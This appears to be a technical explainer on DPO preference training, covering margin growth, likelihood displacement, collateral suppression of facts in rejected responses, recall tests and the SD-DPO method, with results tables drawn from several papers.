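| Flat | Falls | The margin comes from suppressing the rejected response | Which parts of that response fell |
| Falls | Falls further | Likelihood displacement | Which other responses gained |
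| Rises | Rises less | Both responses became more likely | Whether the model now repeats the mistake more often |

The margin grows in all four rows, so it can't tell them apart. It also has no natural ceiling. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when every label is consistent, DPO's margin keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. In one run it reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while the margin under IPO hovered around its target of 5. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, DPO's margin should instead settle at

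$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is about 22 for $\beta=0.1$ and one wrong label in ten. A margin that levels off may therefore reflect noisy labels and says little about the health of the run.

A model with a larger margin can even perform worse. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at many values of $\beta$. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and performance on logic problems was −0.91, so choosing the run with the largest margin would probably have meant choosing one of the weaker models at logic.

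Splitting the curves makes a fall in likelihood easier to interpret. Suppose the chosen Frankenstein response has lost 3 in log-probability. If most of the loss is on the word "Shelley" at the start of the last sentence, the model may now prefer "She". If most of it is on "1797", probability has moved to other tokens, few of which would be true there. The preceding text also matters, because the birth sentence may have become less likely only after 1831, a date the model now seldom writes. If it has also become less likely after 1818, the suppression has spread to a correct context.

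### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if the responses that gain probability are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt at a time and responses of a single token. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements with which a model can agree or disagree. For each of three models, Razin and colleagues first ran one epoch of SFT (one pass through the data) on the preferred tokens. They then trained with DPO on one randomly selected prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs:

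| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
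| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The drops in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, and their size doesn't indicate whether they are harmful. The largest, in Llama-3-8B, was benign because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", while the smallest, in Gemma-2B, moved some probability from "No" to "yes".

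These results differ from the logit calculation for 1818 and 1831, in which the correct date always gained, because that calculation treated each logit as separately adjustable. In a real model, a token's logit is the inner product of the context's hidden representation and the token's vector, so changing the representation changes many logits at once. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

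Suppose these vectors had only one entry, for how affirmative a word is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" then moves the representation by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards affirmation. The logit of "Yes" rises by 1, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" falls by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the logit of "No" up, so whether it rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

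These experiments show that displacement can happen even with short responses and few training pairs. Razin and colleagues found similar results with base models that had no SFT phase, and with IPO. But training on a single prompt is very different from a normal run, so the size of these falls is little evidence of how common catastrophic displacement is. In a later experiment that was closer to practice, they trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused fewer of them than before.

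In the Frankenstein pair, when the probability of "1818" falls, the lost probability might go to "January 1818", which is true, or to "1820", which is false. Neither appears in the pair, so the pair's likelihood curves can't show which one gained. Recording the ten most likely tokens at positions that state a fact gives some indication of where the probability went, and sampling complete answers gives a better one.

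The toy model in *3D-Properties* has four prompts and only ten possible responses, so every response can be tracked. Four responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never occur in the preference data. The chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. Early in training, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later, the chosen responses also became less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. Checking the curves only early in training would have missed the decline in the chosen responses.

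The paper describes this pattern as three properties of DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. In its experiments with different starting probabilities, responses that the model itself might have written started at 0.12 and responses from elsewhere at 0.02. Dispersion was minimal when both responses started at 0.12, and the best response's probability then peaked at about 0.6. This result supports sampling pairs from the current model, but the experiments used a network with only ten possible outputs, so they can't show how large the benefit is in a language model.

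### Is a falling chosen likelihood a fault?

The chosen and rejected responses often both lose probability during DPO training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found this again in a 410-million-parameter model. Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem.

The case that it is a fault relies heavily on reasoning tasks. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built Eurus, a family of models for mathematics, coding and logic. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO and with two other methods, KTO and NCA, which use preference data but also score each response individually. All three runs used about 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solution attempts and 340,000 general pairs.

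| | SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (programming) | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |
| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Mathematics over several turns | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Chosen reward at the end | | below zero | above zero | above zero |

DPO lowered eight of the twelve scores. The rejected reward fell in all three runs, but the chosen reward fell below zero only under DPO. KTO ended with the highest chosen reward and the highest average score, followed by NCA and then DPO. At 70 billion parameters, the DPO run failed because the rewards went to minus infinity.

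Yuan, Cui and colleagues suggest that a falling chosen reward matters more in reasoning than in open conversation because a reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. In conversation, probability lost by one good answer can easily shift to another. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports that late in DPO training, the chosen reward stopped growing while the rejected reward dropped sharply.

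The argument is plausible, but three methods are too few to establish that the chosen reward caused the difference, and their loss functions differ in other ways. A correct solution can also be worded in many ways. The DPO model did improve on problems that it could work through over several turns, even though its chosen reward fell.

The defence of falling likelihood begins with an identity in *From r to Q\** (2024), by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

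$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

KL divergence measures the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model is the negative of this divergence, so it falls below zero whenever the trained model differs from the reference. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-ratio is −0.22, even if the answer that gained probability is the better one.

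Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. The chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall during DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. With SFT first, the chosen and rejected rewards both declined. Without it, the average reward had no clear trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero.

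This explains why a fall after SFT is normal. It can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement without SFT. The identity also holds whether the probability goes to better answers or to false ones. How well the explanation fits a particular run depends on how closely the chosen responses match what the reference model would write.

The likelihood of the chosen response is also an imperfect guide to quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on the same summarisation task and compared the chosen log-ratio on held-out data with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's summaries. As the chosen responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and then fell. They conclude that some decline in likelihood is necessary for improvement. It is safer to conclude only that a model that has learned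 anything has moved away from the reference model, and that after SFT on chosen responses this movement will usually make those responses less likely.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues extended this comparison over four epochs, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept losing it in each of the next three. The model's win rate against its starting point was 51.8 percent after one epoch, 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. With a modified loss that limits the decline in probability, the win rate stayed between 50.6 and 51.0 percent. The early fall in probability therefore did little harm to the summaries, but it was a good predictor of further decline, and by the fourth epoch the model was clearly worse.

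Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) provide the evidence most relevant to correct content. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at several settings. Win rates were highest when the chosen responses had a middling likelihood, and outputs were more varied when that likelihood was lowest. But on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions that test factual recall, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better. The trend was the same when a GPT-4o judge scored the answers, allowing for differences in wording.

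A developer who selects checkpoints by win rate may therefore accept a decline in likelihood that comes with some loss of recall. This evidence doesn't show that collateral suppression caused the lower scores, because it is a correlation across training runs and the questions were not about facts in the rejected responses.

Shi and colleagues also identify two warning signs that a decline has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each position. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy of these tokens (how evenly probability is spread among them) rose at first and then fell, often at about the time the win rate began to drop. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so less likely tokens appeared more often. Both measures take little compute to log, but neither shows which facts are affected.

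### Correct answers outside the preference pairs

A flat chosen curve can be misleading too. Some of Yuan's preference pairs contrasted detailed answers about company filings with shortened versions that lacked figures and dates. Others contrasted correct tool calls with calls to the wrong tool. The loss included an SFT term to keep the likelihood of the chosen response from falling, and it worked. The chosen reward ended close to zero, and at least 96 percent of the margin came from the fall in the rejected reward. The margin on 98 held-out pairs was 6.98, almost the same as in training, so the run looked successful by the usual curves.

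Yuan also tested three tasks with 160 questions each, and measured the log-probability of the correct answers. The figures are averages over eight runs:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change per token, uncompressed model | Change per token, compressed model, from step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.15 | −0.008 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −1.04 | −0.22 |
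| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −1.47 | −1.59 |

The log-probability of the correct answers showed signs of the 30-point drop in accuracy at sorting queries, but the chosen curve did not. How well it tracked the size of the accuracy losses depends on which version of the model was measured. In the uncompressed model, the log-probability of correct tool calls fell about 70 percent as much as that of correct category labels, although accuracy fell much less on tool calls. The gap in log-probability between the two tasks was much wider in the compressed model, which answered the questions, but those measurements start at step 20 and miss the earliest changes.

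A correct answer can lose a lot of probability and still be the model's first choice. A fall of 1.04 in log-probability takes a token from a probability of 0.99 to 0.35, which can still be higher than any alternative. For the extraction task, Yuan therefore also measured wrong answers in the same format, such as one with a different company's ticker symbol. The correct answers lost less log-probability than the wrong ones in all eight runs. The equivalent for Shelley's birth year is to track the log-probabilities of 1797, 1796 and 1798 and see whether the gap between the correct year and the other two narrows.

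Every run included both the SFT term and the rejected responses, so the experiment can't show which of them hurt performance on the sorting task. Likelihood curves in general can't isolate a cause either, so attributing a drop to rejected responses requires a comparison run without them. The curves can show how much less likely a true statement became to follow a particular piece of text, but not whether the model has forgotten the statement.

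## Testing whether known facts and quotations are lost

Asking the reference model and the trained model the same questions shows whether recall has fallen, but not why. Linking a loss to the rejected responses also requires comparing recall of facts that appeared in them with recall of facts that did not.

### A recall test

The developer first asks the reference model several thousand questions with known answers, samples a few replies to each, and keeps the facts the model usually gets right. The developer then searches the preference data and sorts these facts by whether they occur only in rejected responses, only in chosen responses, in both, or in neither. Preference training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of facts that occur in neither, so the rate at which the model forgets them shows how far recall drifts for other reasons.

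String matching will miss some facts and miscount others. A rejected response can state Shelley's birth year without naming her, and 1797 can appear in a sentence about something else. A judge model can check whether a response states the fact, and a person should check a sample of its decisions.

For quotations, the developer supplies the opening words of a passage and scores the model's continuation. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that would also suit ordinary prose. The model wrote up to 64 tokens, choosing the most likely token each time, and the passage counted as memorised if the edit distance to the original was at most 10 percent of the original's length. A control model that had never seen the passage had to fail the same test, which excluded text that is easy to guess. The study left out passages under ten tokens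 and passages that closely resembled the prompts used to elicit them.

Both models then answer the questions again. Retesting the reference model is necessary because the selection favours lucky answers. If that model gets a date right four times in five, it may pass the first round and fail the second. Without the retest, a similar failure by the trained model would look like forgetting.

The following numbers are invented. They are percentages of 500 facts in each group:

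| Where the fact occurs | Reference model, second round | After DPO | Lost | Gained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses only | 96 | 87 | 11 | 2 | −9 |
| Both | 96 | 92 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Chosen responses only | 96 | 97 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Neither | 96 | 93 | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Accuracy fell by 9 points on facts that occurred only in rejected responses and by 3 points on unexposed facts. About 3 points of the larger drop would be general drift, and the other 6 would be associated with exposure. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 6-point difference runs from about 2 to 10. With only 100 facts in each group, it would run from about −3 to 15, and the developer couldn't rule out that exposure made no difference.

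Even a clear gap can have a cause other than exposure, because the groups may differ in other ways. If the model wrote the rejected responses itself, they may contain many weakly learned facts, and the logit calculation predicts that their probabilities will change most. Comparing facts to which the reference model gave similar probabilities reduces this problem, and random assignment removes it. The developer randomly picks half of 1,000 known facts, adds a true sentence about each to a rejected response, and keeps the other half out of the data. This is close to a worst case, since in ordinary data many of the added facts would also appear in chosen responses. A further run with SFT on the chosen responses alone shows how much drift occurs without rejected responses.

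If recall falls only when the question resembles a training prompt, the damage is narrow. If the model can no longer state a birth year but still picks it out of four options, it has probably kept the fact. The log-probability of the correct answer gives a finer measure, provided the scoring stays the same throughout. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this kind of scoring for a treated and a control copy of OLMo 2, using the same token IDs, text windows and positions for every checkpoint. Scoring the endpoints twice gave identical results for each document.

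### Training against correct answers

Yamamoto and Kawahara come close to this test. They knew which facts the preference data covered and asked the model about them before and after training, but they did not keep a group of unexposed facts.

They first gave each model new knowledge through continued pretraining, or further training on plain text. For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 of the articles. The model's accuracy without the articles in view rose from 41.24 to 56.21 percent, where guessing would give 25. For AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, they used 8,819 cases, each with an old fact and a new one. One case is the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976.

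The preference stage followed, with 52,582 pairs for QuALITY and 387,287 for AToKE. In each pair, the chosen response was the reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own. One QuALITY question is about how a character called Charlie reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both responses pick option C, though the rejected one gives longer reasoning. Plain DPO still lowers the probability of the rejected response, including its correct answer.

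GPT-5-mini scored how well each rejected response agreed with the facts, from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counted as wrong. About two thirds of the rejected responses were correct on QuALITY and 85 percent on AToKE. The QuALITY figure depends heavily on the instructions. GPT-5-mini passed about 89 percent of the multiple-choice answers when given only the two responses, and about 67 percent when also given the article. However, the instructions that included the article also covered key terms and nuance, and the score dropped further for answers that reused little of the article's wording. Some of the failed answers may have been true but vague.

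### Reversing the correct pairs

In pairs like the one about Charlie, the main lesson is about style. The chosen responses all follow one template and the model's own answers are usually longer, so every pair teaches the model to write like the template. Dropping the pairs with correct rejected responses would leave this lesson in the others. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead kept those pairs and reversed them, so that training raises the model's own correct answer and lowers the reference answer. They call the method style-debiased DPO, or SD-DPO. For a pair with margin $m$, the loss is

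$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta m) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong}\\[2pt] -w\log\sigma(-\beta m) & \text{if the rejected response is correct}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. The weight follows from requiring the style lessons to cancel. Suppose each of $N$ pairs contributes the same push $s$ towards the template. The normal pairs add $Nps$ and the reversed pairs subtract $wN(1-p)s$, and these are equal when $w=p/(1-p)$. With 300 pairs of which 100 have a wrong rejected response, the weight is 0.5, and the 200 reversed pairs exactly offset the other 100. On AToKE, with $p=0.148$, the weight is about 0.17.

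The cancellation holds only at the start of training, when the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the same for every pair, and only if the style difference is also the same in every pair. Part of the problem also remains, because a reversed pair pushes down the probability of a correct reference answer.

The working version has several additions, including a penalty when the likelihood of a correct rejected response falls below its value under the reference model. It also leaves the end-of-response token out of the loss. In early runs, the reversed pairs had lowered the likelihood of that token along with that of the reference answers, and the model repeated the same sentence until it hit the length limit. The results below therefore reflect the combined effect of the method and all its additions.

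### Results on AToKE

| Model | Share of rejected responses judged correct | Accuracy before preference training | After plain DPO | After SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Plain DPO did the most damage where most of the rejected responses were correct, and almost none where most were wrong. Collateral suppression would produce this pattern. The damage occurred even though the correct answer was the chosen response in every pair. In the recall test's terms, these facts mostly belong to the group that occurs in both responses. A chosen response might be just the name of a club, while the rejected one is a full sentence that ends in the same name. Training then raises the name's probability in one context and lowers it in another, so the two effects need not cancel.

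However, the size of the fall doesn't closely follow the share of correct responses. The Llama and Qwen shares differ by less than two points, yet Qwen's accuracy fell more than twice as much. In the Llama model, accuracy on new facts fell from 0.892 to 0.620 but accuracy on old facts only from 0.878 to 0.855, although the data covered both equally. Before continued pretraining, the model already knew about 15 percent of the old facts and 3 percent of the new ones, which may have made the old facts harder to lose. The Gemma result is also hard to explain simply, because most of its rejected responses were wrong, which should have suited plain DPO, but accuracy didn't improve.

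A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have missed the damage. Under plain DPO, Qwen's accuracy on the AToKE facts fell by 36 points, while its average over six general benchmarks rose from 0.673 to 0.682 and its MMLU score rose from 0.719 to 0.728.

SD-DPO also made Qwen worse on questions about new facts with an explicit date, gaining 725 correct answers but losing 1,001. Of the answers that replaced the lost ones, 71.8 percent belonged to a different case in the data, so the model was mixing up people in its training data.

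Each AToKE result comes from a single random seed. GPT-5-mini graded the final answers, and no person checked its grading. The runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which was harmful on QuALITY, and a lower rate might have reduced the loss.

### Results on QuALITY

The table gives the best accuracy that each run reached and its accuracy at the end, against a starting point of 56.21 percent:

| Learning rate | Plain DPO, best | Plain DPO, final | SD-DPO, best | SD-DPO, final |
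|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.77 | 47.01 | 56.61 | 50.56 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.01 | 54.64 | 59.17 | 57.98 |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.53 | 56.27 | 58.01 | 57.22 |

At the highest learning rate, even plain DPO's best checkpoint scored more than 3 points below the starting score. At the two lower rates, its best checkpoints stayed close to the starting score. Repeating the best SD-DPO run with three seeds gave a mean of 58.55 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so differences of about a point mean little.

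Yamamoto and Kawahara also ran plain DPO on only those pairs whose rejected response the judge had marked wrong. With the judge that saw the article and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy still fell to 48.84. Broken formatting can't explain the fall, since more than 98.5 percent of the outputs followed the answer format. In the unfiltered runs, only 59 to 84 percent did, and Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute part of the loss there to formatting. Much of the damage on QuALITY therefore seems to come from training too hard, whatever the rejected responses contain. Collateral suppression may still have contributed, because a wrong answer can include true details about a story.

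The evidence for the reversal is also mixed. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, SD-DPO beat plain DPO by about 3 points on the same data. Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that removing only the reversal cut accuracy from 59.17 to 55.82, but the two runs used different learning rates. With both at $10^{-6}$, accuracy fell from 56.61 to 55.82, which is well within the variation between seeds.

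Some of plain DPO's trouble on QuALITY also came from response length. The rejected responses were more than twice as long as the chosen ones, and SamPO, a variant of DPO that scores an equal number of tokens from each response, reached 57.32 without any judgement of the facts.

### Forgetting in broader benchmarks

Other work found smaller losses under DPO. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, behaviour and instruction following. When the amount of data, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size were the same, scores fell by an average of 2.7 percent under DPO and 12.7 percent under instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT. Knowledge scores in the main experiments were largely stable under DPO, while instruction fine-tuning lowered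 them by 4.3 percent in the Llama models and 11.3 percent in the Gemma models.

These results are good evidence that DPO doesn't usually cause widespread forgetting, and that a developer who worries about it should look at SFT first. They are weaker evidence about facts in rejected responses, because the knowledge score combines PopQA with five other tests, four of them on mathematics or programming, and Thede and colleagues did not separate facts that appeared in rejected responses from those that didn't. Their training settings list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which usually refers to an added SFT term on the chosen response, so their version of DPO may have been gentler than the plain loss.

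Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, looked at what a model keeps from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight sets of commonsense questions, then on chat data with SFT and a preference method, and asked the commonsense questions again:

| Method | Average accuracy on eight sets | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Win rate on new chat task |
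|---|---|---|---|
| After commonsense training | 85.0 | 74.2 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 73.0 | 11.6 |
| IPO | 85.1 | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| KTO | 76.2 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | 70.5 | 33.6 | 12.7 |
| DPO with low-rank updates | 85.0 | 74.4 | 9.4 |
| RoPO | 85.4 | 74.7 | 13.7 |

Plain DPO lost about one point and SimPO more than 14. A model that had only forgotten the answers to yes-or-no questions would still get about half right by guessing, so scores of 44.5 and 33.6 suggest that many answers were in the wrong form or that the model favoured one reply. The starting scores also seem to have been measured before the SFT on chat data, in which case some of the change came from that stage.

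Yang and colleagues' method, RoPO, limits how training can change the weights. It rotates and stretches the weight vectors in parts of the attention layers but preserves the angles between them, on the theory that those angles encode knowledge. RoPO kept the commonsense scores and did best on the new task. DPO with low-rank updates, which also restricts the changes but doesn't require the angles to stay the same, kept the commonsense scores equally well, though it learned less from the chat data. Restricting the changes therefore seems to be enough to prevent this kind of forgetting.

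Recall can be checked at larger scale in open training pipelines, because some developers, including Olmo 3's, publish recall scores for each stage. But the total score can rise even when recall of some facts falls. If the rejected responses contained the answers to 5 percent of the questions and recall of those answers fell by 20 points, the total would drop by only one point, and a 5-point gain on the other questions would more than offset that drop.

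Recall can also decline because developers select checkpoints by other measures. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes choosing the final 8-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning, by its scores on mathematics and instruction following. Results also don't transfer easily between pipelines. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates in SFT and DPO than the Tulu 3 recipe used, and on QuALITY, plain DPO did visible harm at some learning rates but not others.

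### Erased or harder to elicit

A fact that a model no longer gets right may be erased or only harder to elicit. Yamamoto and Kawahara express the difference as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\Pr(\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{produced}\mid\text{stored})$$

Suppose a model stores 90 percent of a set of facts and produces 98 percent of those when asked, so its accuracy is 0.88. A fall to about 0.74, like the one in the Llama model on AToKE, could mean that it now stores only 75 percent of the facts, or that it still stores 90 percent but produces only 82 percent of those. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. Users see the same result in both, but a developer might be able to undo the second with a different prompt or a little more training.

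Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference training mostly changes what the model produces. They derive a bound in which $S$ is the share of facts stored and $L$ is a constant:

$$|S(\theta)-S(\theta_{\text{ref}})|\le L\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The bound shows that storage changes little when the trained model's outputs stay close to the reference model's, but only by assuming that storage depends solely on the model's outputs for the question. This nearly assumes the conclusion, and a fact that the model stores but doesn't produce barely affects those outputs. The bound is also weak after a run that has moved the model far from the reference model.

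A more persuasive example is a QuALITY question that asks why a character called Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. Before preference training, and again after plain DPO, the model chose the same wrong option in all eight samples and gave no reasons. The SD-DPO model first retold part of the story and then chose the right option in all eight. It was the only model to reliably get 443 of the questions right, but it reliably got 303 others wrong that the other two models got right. Its answers averaged about 200 words, compared with 15 for a plain DPO model. Writing out what it remembers seems to help a model recall facts that it misses when it gives only an answer, and plain DPO trained the model to skip that step by favouring short responses.

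This shows that some knowledge was present but hard to reach before the preference stage. It doesn't show that facts lost under plain DPO were still there, because SD-DPO started from the undamaged model. The preference pairs also contained facts from the articles, so some of the gain may come from new learning.

### What happens to memorised text

Preference training can make a model quote more. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They scored each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur word for word in Wikipedia. They then trained the model with DPO, using a higher-scoring answer as the chosen response and a lower-scoring one of similar length as the rejected response.

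The average score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent on questions like those in training, and from 26.8 to 41.4 percent on questions from another source. The original model gave LeBron James as the answer when asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The trained model correctly gave Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and repeated Wikipedia's phrase about winning the award a record six times. The training pairs contained only the model's own answers, so most of the extra quotation must have come from text it had already memorised.

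The rejected responses in this experiment also contained quotations. When several pairs qualified for a prompt, Zhang and colleagues took the one with the highest average score, which kept the amount of quotation in the rejected response fairly high. Training the model against those responses clearly didn't destroy its general ability to quote. But the score counts any match with Wikipedia, so the model could have lost every passage in the rejected responses and quoted others instead. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, though their data would suit such a test well, since a program can list the passages that occur only in rejected responses and prompt both models to continue them.

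Pappu and colleagues used a different method to follow particular passages through training. They fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model on synthetic Python programs, found 319 that it had memorised, and then applied RLHF with other data. Only 43 to 47 percent of the 319 still met the test for memorisation afterwards, although the paper's abstract states more favourably that memorised examples mostly survive. The programs were not in the data for the reward model or the reinforcement learning, so these losses are drift in text that preference training did not use. A recall test for quotations could therefore badly overstate the harm from rejected responses if it had no comparison group of quotations absent from the preference-training data.

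How much text survived also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. Before RLHF, the model reproduced file paths that resembled personal information in 54.8 percent of completions. With a strong penalty for moving away, the rate did not change. With a weaker penalty it was 46.8 percent, and with the weakest it was 12.6 percent. A low rate doesn't prove that the text was erased, because the test used only one prompt and one most likely continuation for each passage, and a small change early in a continuation can change the rest of the text.

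Training on chosen responses can also make a model memorise text. When Pappu and colleagues trained Gemma models directly on preference data with IPO, the models memorised 18 to 20 percent of the programs labelled as preferred. When the same programs were used only to train a reward model, the Gemini model memorised 0.9 percent of them. A developer who groups text from chosen responses with text from rejected ones could therefore miss a loss, because gains from the chosen responses would offset it.

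The most direct evidence that penalised text can remain in the parameters comes from an artificial experiment. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on passwords of 16 tokens, each token drawn from 26 possibilities. After an initial stage in which the model learned to write random passwords, the training went as follows:

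1. With the word "regular" in front, DPO used random passwords as chosen responses and 2,560 fixed passwords as rejected ones. Half of the network stayed frozen.
2. With the word "reverse" in front, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to produce 95 percent of the fixed passwords, while the DPO training continued.
3. Roger then measured the likelihood of the other 5 percent after "reverse", where the model had never seen them.

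At their peak during training, the held-out passwords were 13 percent more likely per token than chance. This made a whole 16-token password about seven times as likely as a random guess, though still very unlikely. The effect appeared in all eight runs, while random passwords stayed slightly below chance. The held-out passwords had appeared in training only as rejected responses, so DPO must have stored information about them while training the model against them.

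The effect was small and depended on the two different prefixes and the frozen layers. It disappeared when the held-out share reached 25 percent. Roger also studied text that the model had never known, not facts it learned in pretraining. Even so, the experiment shows that a penalty does not simply delete text from a model. Part of what DPO changed was a rule about when to produce the passwords, and further training could partly reverse that rule in another context.

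The same design can test whether lost facts are recoverable. Suppose that after DPO, a model no longer gives 200 facts that appeared in rejected responses. A developer can briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on questions about other lost facts, in the same format, and then ask about the 200. If many of them return, they were still stored in the model, because the fine-tuning data didn't include them. Fine-tuning a copy of the reference model in the same way shows how much of the improvement is general. If the facts don't return, they may still be recoverable with a longer run or a different kind of question.

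## Finding the cause of new hallucinations

Collateral suppression can make a model give new wrong answers, but other effects of the same training run can too, and these causes need different fixes.

### From a lost fact to a false one

Suppose a rejected response says "Shelley was born in London in 1797" and the chosen response doesn't mention her birth. DPO lowers the probability of "1797" after "in London in". The probabilities of all next tokens have to sum to one, so other tokens gain whatever "1797" loses. The plausible alternatives are nearly all wrong years. If one of them overtakes "1797", the model's most likely sentence gives the wrong year with the same fluency.

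Much of the lost probability goes to the strongest remaining candidate. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, explains it with a model in which only the last layer learns. Training against a token $y$ moves the logits against the gradient $e_y-p$, so a step of size $s$ changes them by

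$$\Delta z_y=-s(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_j=s\,p_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The new probability of each other token is

$$p_j'=\frac{p_j\,e^{s p_j}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ rescales the total to one. The most likely of the other tokens always gains. The rest gain only if $s\,p_j>\log Z$, so an unlikely token can lose probability even though the loss never targeted it.

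The table applies one step with $s=1$ to two invented models, treating each year as a single token:

| Birth year | Model A, before | Model A, after a penalty on 1797 | Model B, before | Model B, after a penalty on 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797 (true) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1798 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1795 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1792 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

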